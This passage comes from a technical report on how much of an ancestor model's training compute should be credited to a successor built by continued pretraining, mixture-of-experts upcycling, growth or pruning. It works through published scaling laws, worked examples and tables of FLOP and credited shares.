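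The usual remedy is replay, mixing some of the old data into the new. Zheng and colleagues tried English shares from 1 to 80 per cent. The loss on English still rose early in training but ended below its starting value, even with very little replay. The loss on Chinese depended only on the compute spent on Chinese text. A developer who uses 30 per cent replay therefore needs about 1.4 times as much compute to reach a given Chinese loss as one who uses none. All of it counts as last-run compute, although the 30 per cent spent on replay serves mainly to preserve what the ancestor had already learned.

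Long training can also reduce a model's plasticity, its ability to learn from new text. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested this on models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model for up to 48 cycles, each covering eight languages in turn with 5 billion fresh tokens per language. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

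In the larger models, the first cycles made Vietnamese easier to learn. The biggest model improved by a little over 1.5 per cent, measured by the area under the loss curve. Later cycles reversed the trend. The two smallest models got worse right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model got worse after the seventh, when it had trained on 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per parameter.

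Few developers train anywhere near that long. The 8-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues used was trained on 6 trillion tokens, or 750 per parameter. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that although larger models start to decline later, they do so after fewer tokens per parameter. Their largest model had 314 million parameters, too few to show where the limit lies for a model with a trillion. They also saw the decline when they mixed the languages from the beginning, so it doesn't require a sudden change of data.

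### The first large measurements, from English to Chinese

The experiment on English and Chinese was part of the first broad attempt to measure the head start that an ancestor gives. Zheng and colleagues trained three sets of models in 40 sizes, up to 5.5 billion parameters. The first set learned English from random weights, the second learned Chinese from random weights, and the third learned Chinese starting from the English models. Each training run used 20 tokens per parameter.

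Starting from the English weights saved 25 to 50 per cent of the compute needed to reach a given loss on Chinese text. For example, the 5.5-billion-parameter model needed 70 billion tokens to reach the loss that a model trained from scratch reached after 110 billion. The English model it started from had also been trained on 110 billion tokens, so its credited share is the 40 billion tokens saved divided by 110 billion, or 36 per cent.

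The percentage saved shrank as training went on. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the ancestor gives a head start without changing how the loss falls afterwards, because a simple fit of loss against compute gave almost the same exponent with and without an ancestor (0.0575 and 0.0579). But in their more detailed fit, which separates model size from tokens, the exponent on tokens was 0.30 for models trained from scratch and 0.20 for those that started from English. A smaller exponent means the loss falls more slowly, so the from-scratch models should eventually catch up.

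The experiment could not isolate the effect of training the ancestor for longer. Every English model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so larger ancestors were also trained on more text. Zheng and colleagues found that larger models transferred more, and they acknowledge that the extra English text may explain part of this. Developers today often reuse ancestors trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter.

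### A law with two token counts

Liew and Kato separately varied the number of tokens in the first stage (D1) and the second stage (D2), in more than 450 runs that covered both continued pretraining and enlarging a model. The first stage always used web text. For continued pretraining, the second stage used either code or web pages about mathematics. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on all 25 combinations of five D1 values and five D2 values, and measured the final loss on held-out text of the kind used in the second stage.

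They required any formula for the results to satisfy two conditions. With the ancestor fixed, the loss should fall as a power of D2, as it does in ordinary training. With the second stage fixed, it should fall as a power of D1, because a better-trained ancestor should give a better successor. This formula satisfies both:

L = A × D1^(−a1) × D2^(−a2 + a3 × log D1) + E

The logarithm is natural, E is again the floor, and A, a1, a2 and a3 are positive constants. Without a3, doubling D2 would remove the same percentage of the reducible loss whatever the ancestor. The term a3 × log D1, which Liew and Kato call the interaction term, weakens D2's exponent as D1 grows. After a longer first stage, the successor therefore starts at a lower loss but improves more slowly, an effect they call saturation.

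They arrived at the same term from the data by fitting a separate power law in D2 for each of the five ancestors. The exponent decreased roughly linearly with the logarithm of D1.

Liew and Kato compared the law with four rivals. The first drops the interaction term. The second is additive and gives each stage its own term, A × D1^(−a1) + F × D2^(−a2) + E. The third multiplies the two stages but adds a constant to the first, (A × D1^(−a1) + F) × D2^(−a2) + E. The last pools the tokens, A × (D1 + D2)^(−a) + E, which in effect assumes that the lineage sum is the right count. For every formula except the last, they fitted 24 runs at a time and predicted the one left out, so that a formula could not do better just by using an extra constant to overfit the data. The table gives the typical error in the loss, in thousandths.

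| Second stage | With interaction | Without interaction | Hybrid | Additive | Pooled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 21.3 |
| Mathematics | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 23.5 |
| With 25 per cent replay | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.6 | – |
| From a checkpoint saved before the rate decayed | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.3 | – |

The pooled formula is by far the least accurate. On code and mathematics its error is about 13 times that of the interaction law, so the experiments show that a token of web text and a token of code do not count equally when the subject changes. Liew and Kato expect pooling to work when the second stage uses the same data as the first (r = 1).

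The evidence for the interaction term is weaker but consistent. Dropping it raises the error by a third for code and by about four fifths for mathematics, and the fitted a3 is positive in every setting tested. Restarting after the learning rate had decayed is unlikely to have caused the saturation, because the same law fitted best when training continued from a checkpoint saved before the decay (last row of the table).

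Of the rival formulas in the table, only the pooled one has a constant credited share, which it fixes at 1. A more flexible formula, A × (r × D1 + D2)^(−a) + E, would count each first-stage token as a fixed fraction r of a second-stage token and estimate r from the data. It would be the natural choice for a regulator who wanted a single discount for ancestors, but the comparison does not show how much worse it would fit.

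### A worked example

To turn the law into a credited share, one also needs the loss of models trained from scratch on the same text. Liew and Kato fitted that too, in a second set of experiments with six model sizes from 15 million to 1.1 billion parameters, N. For code, their constants give these two formulas:

From scratch: L = 8.143 × D^(−0.113) + 27.286 × N^(−0.234) + 0.105

After continued pretraining: L = 15.062 × D1^(−0.048) × D2^(−0.126 + a3 × log D1) + 27.234 × N^(−0.238) + 0.105

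They give a3 as 0.001, which is too coarse for this purpose. The unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0015, and it is multiplied by the product of two logarithms, which is close to 600. If their largest model, with 1.086 billion parameters, trained on 74 billion tokens of web text and then on 10 billion tokens of code, the from-scratch equivalent would be 3 trillion tokens with a3 at 0.0005, 219 billion at 0.001, and 16 billion at 0.0015.

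Another of their results gives a more precise estimate of a3. They extrapolate that a 7-billion-parameter model whose ancestor trained on 10 trillion tokens would lose its lead over a model trained from scratch after about 300 billion tokens of code. Setting the two formulas equal at that point and solving for a3 gives 0.0015. The answer hardly depends on the exact crossing point, since 350 billion tokens would give the same value to four decimal places.

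With a3 at 0.0015, the calculation for the smaller model takes four steps.

1. The exponent on D2 is −0.126 + 0.0015 × log(74 billion), or −0.088. The part of the loss that depends on tokens is then 0.591.
2. Adding 0.193 for the model's size and the floor of 0.105 gives a loss of 0.889.
3. A from-scratch model of the same size has a size term of 0.210 and the same floor, which leaves 0.574 for the part that depends on tokens. Solving 8.143 × D^(−0.113) = 0.574 gives D = 15.6 billion.
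4. The ancestor has saved 5.6 billion tokens of code. Dividing by its 74 billion tokens gives r = 0.08.

Because the model's size never changes, shares of tokens are also shares of compute. The successor's last run took 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its lineage sum is 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Its from-scratch equivalent, the compute that would make a model trained from scratch as good at code, is 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 1.6 times the compute of the last run and less than a fifth of the lineage sum.

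The same calculation with other values of D2 shows that r is not a constant.

| Code tokens in the second stage | From-scratch code tokens for the same loss | Credited share of the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.5 billion | 2% |
| 10 billion | 16 billion | 8% |
| 50 billion | 57 billion | 10% |
| 100 billion | 101 billion | 1% |
| 200 billion | 177 billion | −31% |

The share at first grows as the second stage gets longer, consistent with the 2021 finding by Hernandez and colleagues that pretraining multiplies the value of new data. It then falls because the from-scratch model improves faster. Each doubling of tokens cuts the token-dependent part of the loss by 7.5 per cent for the from-scratch model and about 6 per cent for the successor. The last two rows are extrapolations, since Liew and Kato trained this model on no more than about 74 billion tokens in either stage.

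Training the ancestor on more tokens lowers the loss only slightly. In this example, doubling D1 to 148 billion tokens would lower the token-dependent part of the loss by less than 1 per cent, while doubling the code tokens would lower it by 6 per cent. But the lineage sum would nearly double in the first case and rise by only 12 per cent in the second.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, under the same formulas, 10 trillion ancestor tokens are worth only about 29 billion tokens of code if the developer adds 30 billion more tokens of code, a credited share of 0.3 per cent.

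### What the example assumes

The baseline is a model of the same size, trained from random weights on code alone and tested on held-out code. Each of these choices affects r. A developer free to choose the model's size could reach the same loss with less compute, which would make the from-scratch equivalent smaller. Testing on code also makes the ancestor's compute look less useful, because web text is an inefficient way to learn programming. The from-scratch model would be nearly useless for anything except code, so Liew and Kato's advice to start afresh once there are more than 300 billion tokens of domain data makes sense only for a developer who cares about that domain alone.

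The credited share, r, can be positive on one test and negative on another. Zheng and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens of English and then 28 billion of Chinese, the standard 20 tokens per parameter in each stage. If the English training saved 25 per cent of the Chinese tokens by the end of the run, the bottom of the range they report, a from-scratch model would have needed about 37 billion Chinese tokens to match it, which makes r one third. On English, the model's loss was 2.40 after the first stage and 3.68, much worse, after the second. A from-scratch model would need fewer than 28 billion English tokens to reach 3.68, less than the second stage alone used, so r is negative. Replay, which mixes some English into the second stage, would raise the English figure.

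The experiments were also small. The largest model that Liew and Kato trained has about 1.1 billion parameters, and their example with 10 trillion ancestor tokens uses more than a hundred times as many as the longest first stage they ran for that model. They held back the 10 per cent of runs with the lowest losses as a check, and the law predicted those well, but that was a much shorter extrapolation. They estimate that the whole project took around 3,000 hours on a single graphics processor, worth about 6,000 dollars, so a laboratory with ordinary resources could repeat it at ten or a hundred times the size.

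Liew and Kato fitted only loss, which may barely reflect some of the skills that continued pretraining teaches. There is also no agreed explanation for the saturation. Of the quantities they tracked, only the size of the corrections during the second stage changed clearly with D1. The overall size of the weights did not, and a preliminary measurement of how sharply the loss changes around the trained weights showed at most a faint trend. They ask developers to publish how many tokens a base model has trained on and to release intermediate checkpoints, which may be better starting points than the finished model.

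### Estimating an ancestor's worth from its loss

Zhou and colleagues needed a similar quantity to choose the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text used for each update). The best values depend on how far along a model is, which a developer who continues someone else's model has to guess. The researchers train small models from scratch on the new data and fit the usual curve of loss against compute. They then measure the ancestor's loss on the new data before any further training and convert it into compute by inverting the curve, as in the calculation of C_eq.

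Zhou and colleagues call the result the equivalent pretraining compute, C_pre. It is the compute that training from scratch would need to match the ancestor, not the successor. They add the compute of the planned run to C_pre and choose settings that suit the total.

The credited compute, C_pre, is a tiny fraction of the compute that went into the ancestors. Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6PD formula. Its C_pre is 7.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.2 per cent of that. The other ancestor is a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, and pretraining it on 5 trillion tokens took 9 × 10²² FLOP. Its C_pre is 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.3 per cent.

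The first of these is close to the 0.3 per cent that follows from Liew and Kato's formulas for a model of nearly the same size, but the agreement is partly luck. The new data differed, being 82 per cent general web text, on which an ancestor ought to do better than on pure code. The curve also came from models of only 100 million and 500 million parameters. All the small runs together used 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, barely more than the C_pre of the larger model, so Zhou and colleagues were extrapolating their curve far beyond any single run. They say the constants may need refitting for models above 70 billion parameters.

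Their own check supports counting some of the ancestor's compute but hardly tests how much. They continued training both models with three sets of settings, which counted none of the ancestor's compute, all of it, or C_pre (about one per cent of it). The average benchmark scores were, in that order, 50.4, 51.1 and 51.3 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 55.2, 56.8 and 56.9 for the mixture-of-experts model. Ignoring the ancestor clearly hurt, but counting all of its compute and counting about one per cent gave scores within 0.2 points of each other.

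The method also treats the ancestor's worth as a fixed amount that the developer can add to the compute of any later run, but under Liew and Kato's law it varies with the length of that run. In the example above, the ancestor's 74 billion tokens save 1.5 billion tokens of code if the second stage is 1 billion tokens long, 7.4 billion if it is 50 billion long, and almost nothing if it is 100 billion long. Still, an analyst could apply the method to any openly published base model without the developer's help, because it requires only the ancestor's weights, a sample of the new data and some small training runs.

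### When more pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune

The second stages discussed so far were long, but most base models go through a much shorter one, fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Extra compute spent on the earlier model can be wasted there too. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took published checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each in the same way on a public set of assistant conversations.

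Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints got steadily better with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 per cent on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and by about 2 per cent on the science questions of the ARC benchmark. It performed at the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, despite using twice the pretraining compute.

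Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and put the turning point at about 2.5 trillion tokens for this model. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This would make sense if tokens per parameter matter, because the larger model had only about 430 and would have needed about 17 trillion tokens to match the smaller model's ratio.

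To find the cause, they trained much smaller models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens. They first added random noise to the finished weights, and the same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity to changes in the weights grows, so a longer run still gives a better model after the noise is added. Later the sensitivity grows faster, and the extra damage from a given change outweighs the gain from more training. Fine-tuning behaved the same way when they held the learning rate fixed.

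A developer can limit the harm by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, but the model then learns the new task less well. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining still helped when the best learning rate fell quickly as pretraining got longer. When that rate fell slowly or stayed the same, the model lost some of its general ability and sometimes also did worse on the task itself.

Later researchers have accepted the effect and argued about its cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at a range of learning rates and compared them once they had learned the fine-tuning data equally well. Those trained at lower learning rates had kept more of their general ability. They attribute the overtraining itself to the decay of the learning rate at the end of pretraining,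 which they argue leaves the model where small changes to the weights change the loss a great deal.

If they are right, the penalty comes partly from the learning-rate schedule and partly from the number of tokens. The published OLMo checkpoints cannot separate the two effects, because they all come from one run and the learning rate was lower at each later checkpoint. To address this, Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero at the end of every run in their small-scale experiments. Sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens, so the learning-rate decay is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

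*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning, which switches abruptly from pretraining text to fine-tuning examples, with two gentler methods. One shifts gradually from the first to the second, and the other mixes in a constant share of pretraining text throughout. At the learning rate that was best for the fine-tuning task, both methods did well on that task and lost less from overtraining than ordinary fine-tuning did.

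The credited share therefore depends partly on the skill of the developer who inherits the model. Two companies could start from the same checkpoint, spend the same compute and train on the same new data, yet be credited with different shares of the ancestor's compute because only one used replay and small update steps. Their declared FLOP would not reveal this difference.

### Does the gain survive reinforcement learning?

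Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work, although it now takes up much of the compute in models such as Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives some evidence from an experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B, in which versions with a lower loss before reinforcement learning earned a higher reward afterwards. Cursor gave the versions three different amounts of continued pretraining, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and measured the loss on its own codebase.

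This result differs from the results on overtraining because the two experiments varied different things. Springer and colleagues lengthened the ancestor's general pretraining and then tuned it for a narrower job. Cursor kept the ancestor fixed and lengthened the training on code, the subject of the reinforcement learning that followed. Extra compute spent on the final subject improved the finished model, while extra compute spent on general text stopped doing so past a point. That fits Liew and Kato's law, in which D2 has most of the effect once D1 is large.

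Cursor saw no sign of saturation in Composer 2's continued pretraining either. The loss on its codebase fell steadily and logarithmically until the end of the run. This doesn't show how much Kimi K2.5 contributed. All three Qwen versions started from the same checkpoint, and Cursor trained no model from random weights for comparison, so the experiment ranks last runs on a common base but gives no value for r.

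## Upcycling, growth and pruning: when the successor has a different size

Continued pretraining keeps a model's size the same, but developers also use old checkpoints to start models of a different size. They turn a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model (upcycling), add layers or widen the existing ones (growth), or remove parts (pruning). This complicates the credited share, r, because training on a token no longer takes the same compute in the ancestor as in the successor.

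### How upcycling works

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Upcycling changes only the feed-forward blocks.

1. The developer copies everything else, including the attention weights, into the new model.
2. In place of each feed-forward block, the developer puts several copies of it, called experts.
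3. The developer adds a router, a small network with random weights. For every token it picks the few experts that score highest and gives them weights that add up to one.
4. Training on next-token prediction then resumes, with a small penalty if the router sends too many tokens to the same expert.

At the start, the new model gives the same output as the old one. The experts are identical, so a weighted average of their outputs equals the output of the original block, whichever experts the random router picks.

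That property also causes a problem, because little drives identical experts to specialise. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) therefore erased randomly chosen parts of each copy and refilled them with random numbers of similar size. Others have found such changes unhelpful. In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) saw no advantage in preliminary tests and copied the weights unchanged.

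Recent MoE models use many small experts, so developers have to split the old block as well as copy it. Jiang and colleagues cut each block of the dense model Qwen3-0.6B into slices and made them into experts. The dense model adds up its slices at full strength, but the weights a router gives to experts sum to one, so with eight slices the output would shrink to an eighth. Jiang and colleagues therefore doubled all three weight matrices in every expert, which raises the output about eightfold. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) instead describes duplicating the router's parameters along with the slices, so that each token always gets one copy of every slice.

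### Total parameters, active parameters and FLOP per token

In the models that Liew and colleagues trained, a layer has about 4d² attention parameters and 12d² feed-forward parameters, where d is the number of values that represent each token. Upcycling to n experts with k active gives

Total parameters per layer = (4 + 12n) × d²

Active parameters per layer = (4 + 12k) × d²

The dense layer has 16d² parameters. With eight experts and two active, a common choice, the MoE layer has 100d² parameters, of which 28d² are active. The MoE has 6.25 times as many parameters as the dense model, but training on a token takes 1.75 times as much compute. Their largest dense model, with 1.09 billion parameters, becomes an MoE with 6.8 billion, of which 1.9 billion are active. Compute per training token rises from 6.5 × 10⁹ to 1.14 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

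Smaller experts can keep the compute per token almost constant. Each token in Marco-Nano, one of the two models upcycled from Qwen3-0.6B, uses eight experts that are together as wide as the original block. The model has 8 billion parameters, but still only about 0.6 billion are active for each token.

### The upcycling law and its threshold

Liew and colleagues first upcycled a dense model with about 100 million parameters, using web text for all training. For each of four combinations of total and active experts, they tested five token counts before upcycling (D1) and five after (D2). The two-stage law that Liew and Kato later applied to continued pretraining fit the results best. In this law, a longer first stage lowers the starting loss but slows later progress. Dropping the term for the interaction between D1 and D2 raised the error from 0.003 to 0.0095 with eight experts and two active,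 but made almost no difference with four experts and two active.

They then kept eight experts with two active and varied the dense model's size, N1, from 15 million to 1.09 billion parameters. Their constants give these formulas:

From scratch: L = 32.0 × D^(−0.161) + 7.05 × N1^(−0.080) + 0.165

After upcycling: L = 16.3 × D1^(−0.043) × D2^(−0.085 + 0.000798 × log D1) + 8.53 × N1^(−0.112) + 0.165

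They define a threshold, D*, as the number of tokens at which an MoE trained from scratch matches an upcycled one that trained on D* tokens before upcycling and another D* after. Below it, the upcycled model is ahead. Above it, training from scratch is more efficient. Their approximate solution is

D* = 4 × (N1 / 10⁹)^(−0.7 + 0.04 × log(N1 / 10⁹)) billion tokens

The logarithms are natural. With base-10 logarithms, the curves from the two fitted formulas for a model with 1 billion parameters would not meet even at a trillion tokens.

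For a dense model with 1 billion parameters, D* is 4 billion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, the exponent is −0.62 and D* is about 1.2 billion tokens. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest dense model in the experiments had about 1 billion parameters. Developers normally train far beyond either threshold. For example, Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 1,700 times D*.

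At the threshold, r is zero, because the from-scratch model has used exactly as many tokens as the upcycled model used after upcycling.

The formula gives only an approximate threshold, because the two loss curves cross at a shallow angle. For 1 billion parameters, the predicted losses differ by at most 0.015, the law's typical error on the runs held back to test it, anywhere between about 1.5 billion and 11 billion tokens. The formula also assumes equally long stages, but most developers who upcycle a published model inherit a much longer first stage than they could afford to run themselves.

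### A worked example with a longer first stage

The fitted formulas also give r when the stages differ in length. Because a token takes 1.75 times as much compute in the MoE as in the dense model,

r = 1.75 × (D_eq − D2) / D1

where D_eq is the number of tokens a from-scratch MoE would need to reach the same loss. In the table, the ancestor is the largest dense model, trained on 74 billion tokens, the longest first stage in the experiments. Its training took 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

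| Tokens after upcycling | Last-run compute (FLOP) | Lineage sum (FLOP) | From-scratch tokens for the same loss | Credited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 15 billion | 11% |
| 20 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 7.1 × 10²⁰ | 24 billion | 9% |
| 37 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 37 billion | about 0 |
| 74 billion | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 61 billion | −30% |

An error of 0.015 in the loss would shift the share by about 4 percentage points in the first row and more than 20 in the last. Rounding in the published constants adds similar uncertainty. The downward trend is more reliable than any single figure.

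The shares are low even though both stages used the same kind of text. One reason is that MoE models learn more per unit of compute. In the same fits, an MoE trained from scratch needs roughly 14 billion tokens to reach the loss that the dense ancestor reached after 74 billion, using a third of the compute. So even before upcycling, the ancestor's training is equivalent to only about a third as much MoE compute. The other reason is that the upcycled model learns more slowly than an MoE trained from scratch. Each doubling of tokens removes about 11 per cent of the token-dependent loss when the MoE starts from scratch, but only about 4 per cent after upcycling from this ancestor.

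### Why earlier studies seem to disagree

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced the method in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022). They upcycled image models and several sizes of T5, a language model from Google, converting half of the feed-forward blocks to 32 experts each. After extra training that used 46 to 55 per cent of the dense models' original training compute, the upcycled T5 models scored 1.5 to 2 points above the dense originals on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The same MoE trained from scratch caught up with an upcycled T5 after using about 120 per cent of the dense model's compute.

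That last figure can be read in two ways that imply very different credit. Liew and colleagues take it to mean that an ancestor trained on 2 trillion tokens and an upcycled model trained on 0.4 trillion more would match 2.4 trillion tokens of training from scratch. That would save the ancestor's full 2 trillion tokens, a credited share r of about 1 if every token took the same compute. But Komatsuzaki and colleagues plot both models against the compute spent after the dense checkpoint, and their caption appears to mark where the two curves meet. On this reading, both models had used 120 per cent by then, so r was zero. The second reading fits the plot better, and it fits Komatsuzaki and colleagues' remark that training from scratch may be preferable for budgets above 100 per cent.

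The ancestor was worth more in shorter runs. Komatsuzaki and colleagues report that upcycled models also beat sparse models trained from scratch with as much compute as the dense ancestor had used. If the upcycled models' further training used about 50 per cent of that amount, the figure given for their gains over dense models, the ancestor was worth at least half its compute at that point.

The negative result comes from the 2024 study of OLMoE, an open MoE model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), as summarised in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026). The OLMoE team upcycled OLMo-1B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, into an MoE with eight experts, two of them active. The upcycled model led at first, but an MoE trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and began to pull ahead near 600 billion. Training OLMo-1B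 had taken about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. If upcycling increased active parameters by the usual factor of 1.75, each MoE had used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP when the from-scratch model caught up. The upcycled model's lineage sum was then more than three times the compute of the equally good from-scratch model.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies stopped training at different points. In both, the upcycled model starts ahead and the from-scratch model eventually catches up. Komatsuzaki and colleagues concentrated on extra training of 20 to 100 per cent of the ancestor's compute, mostly before the from-scratch model caught up, while the OLMoE team trained past that point.

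"Efficient" also means different things in these studies. Komatsuzaki and colleagues treat the ancestor's compute as already spent and compare the options from there. Liew and colleagues also consider a developer with a fixed budget and no existing model, and find that training from scratch always gives a lower loss than training a dense model first and upcycling it. Upcycling could therefore be the rational choice for a developer who already has a good dense model, and training from scratch for one who doesn't.

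Technical differences contributed too. Tao and colleagues note that OLMo-1B lacked a feature that stabilises attention, and that its random initialisation method also made the upcycled model less stable. The two studies also used different routing methods and model types.

Liew and colleagues' law doesn't exactly reproduce the OLMoE result. For a dense model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the formulas put the upcycled MoE ahead by about 0.03 in loss after 500 billion more tokens, but the OLMoE team saw a tie. Rounding in the published constants could explain a gap that small, but so could extrapolation, because the first stage is 27 times longer than any in the experiments behind the formulas.

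### Recent models

Developers have used this evidence to reach opposite decisions for training runs of almost the same length. Tao and colleagues chose to train Ai2's new MoE models from scratch because they plan for trillions of tokens, like the 5 trillion in the original OLMoE recipe, and an upcycled model loses its lead long before that. They accept that upcycling may suit short runs. Jiang and colleagues upcycled both of their models and then trained them on 5.1 trillion tokens. In their test, the upcycled model learned much faster, but the test ran for only 100 billion tokens, which is 2 per cent of the eventual run and well inside the period when the OLMoE team also saw a lead.

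Developers are also changing the method. *EMO* (2026) describes single-step upcycling to a large number of experts as too aggressive and adds experts in stages instead. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) reports on a multimodal model upcycled from the dense model Wan2.2 5B. Its developers filled each of 128 small experts with a different random selection of one fourteenth of the old block's neurons (the units inside a feed-forward block), so almost every neuron ends up in at least one expert. Both methods still have the disadvantage that the ancestor's compute went into training a dense model.

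### Growing a dense model

A developer can also enlarge a dense model and keep it dense. In stacking, the developer copies the whole sequence of layers and places the copy on top of the original, so a model with 14 layers becomes one with 28. In widening, the developer duplicates neurons and reduces their output weights to compensate, so the enlarged model starts out computing the same function. Stacking doesn't preserve the function, but it works well in practice.

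A widened model that starts with almost the same loss as its ancestor won't necessarily train well. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) points out that the optimizer's running averages and the learning-rate schedule can change how it trains.

Liew and Kato doubled the size of a model with about 100 million parameters, once by stacking and once by widening, then trained each larger model further on the same web text. Ancestor tokens and successor tokens did not count equally, even though the data was the same. A formula that pooled the tokens had an error of 0.025 for stacking and 0.032 for widening, while the law with the interaction term had an error of 0.003 for both. Dropping that term raised the error by 70 per cent for widening and almost tripled it for stacking.

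Their longest runs show directly, without a fitted formula, how much later compute extra ancestor training saves. They trained one model with 520 million parameters on 9.2 billion tokens and another on 74 billion, stacked each to about a billion parameters, and continued training. After 148 billion more tokens, the losses were 2.200 and 2.191 respectively, and the model with the shorter first stage needed about 17 billion further tokens to close that gap. The other model's extra 65 billion ancestor tokens had therefore saved about 17 billion tokens of training after stacking. Each token takes twice as much compute in the larger model, so the compute saved was roughly half the extra compute spent on the ancestor. By 258 billion tokens the gap had halved, to about three times the estimated noise.

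The same experiment on a tiny model, stacked from 15 million to 30 million parameters, showed no lasting benefit from training the ancestor longer. One ancestor trained on 0.3 billion tokens and the other on 32 times as many, 9.2 billion. After 9.2 billion tokens of further training, about 300 per parameter, the model with the shorter-trained ancestor had a loss of 3.070 and the other had a loss of 3.074. That gap, in favour of the shorter first stage, is about three times the estimated noise. After 27.7 billion tokens, the two losses were too close to tell apart.

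Growth seems to preserve more of the ancestor's compute than upcycling does. Liew and Kato, again assuming equal token counts in both stages, calculate a stacking threshold of 13 trillion tokens for an ancestor with 100 billion parameters. For 1 billion parameters, their approximate formula gives about 90 trillion tokens, against 4 billion for upcycling. These are enormous extrapolations, and neither figure is very trustworthy by itself, but the gap is too wide to ignore. It probably arises because the two methods have different baselines. A grown dense model is compared with a dense model trained from scratch, which learns about as efficiently as the ancestor did, while an upcycled model is compared with an MoE, which learns much more per unit of compute.

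Developers do use growth for large models, and sometimes the choice of count then makes little difference. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training a half-depth version of a large MoE on tens of billions of tokens, stacking it to 28 layers, and continuing the same training schedule and token count. In tests on a model with 6 billion active parameters, the loss rose just after stacking, then fell faster than from random weights and ended lower. Tens of billions of tokens on a half-size model are a tiny part of a run of trillions, so the lineage sum and the last-run compute would be almost the same. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) considers ancestors trained for much longer, and reports that the average size of the weights settles into a pattern from the first layer to the last as training proceeds. Stacking breaks this pattern by putting early layers after late ones, while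 inserting each copy among the original layers preserves it.

### Pruning a large model into a small one

Upcycling and growth produce a successor that is larger than its ancestor and usually better. In pruning, the developer removes layers, neurons or experts from a large model, then trains the smaller model on relatively few tokens to recover lost performance. The lineage sum includes all the compute used to train the large model, even though much of what that compute produced has been discarded.

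*TraceNAS* (2026) documents a clear case. Its developers pruned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 6.7 billion parameters by their count, down to 2.7 billion and trained the result on 50 billion tokens. With the 2 trillion tokens of Llama 2's pretraining, the 6PD formula gives these figures:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 6.7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10²² | 70.2 |
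| Pruned model, last run | 2.7 billion | 50 billion | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 63.1 |
| Pruned model, lineage sum | – | – | 8.1 × 10²² | 63.1 |

The lineage sum is 100 times the last-run compute and 1 per cent higher than the compute of the original model, which scores seven points more. Further training seemed unlikely to close the gap soon, since the score rose from 60.7 after 10 billion tokens to 62.8 after 20 billion, but only to 63.1 after 50 billion.

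Last-run compute errs in the other direction, as an experiment at Alibaba illustrates. In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-Next, an MoE model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They removed the last 12 of its 48 layers, narrowed the rest by a quarter and merged the 512 experts in each layer into 256, which left 23 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. They then trained this pruned model and a model of the same design with random starting weights on 120 billion tokens each. Both learned partly from the original model's predictions. By the 6PD formula, both had a last-run compute of 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, but the pruned model averaged 73.5 over eight tests and the one from random weights 61.7. Qwen3-Next averaged 82.7.

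Part of the benefit came from training on Qwen3-Next's predictions, and without them the pruned model averaged 70.0. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, running Qwen3-Next over the 120 billion tokens to produce these predictions adds about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, half as much again as the pruned model's own training.

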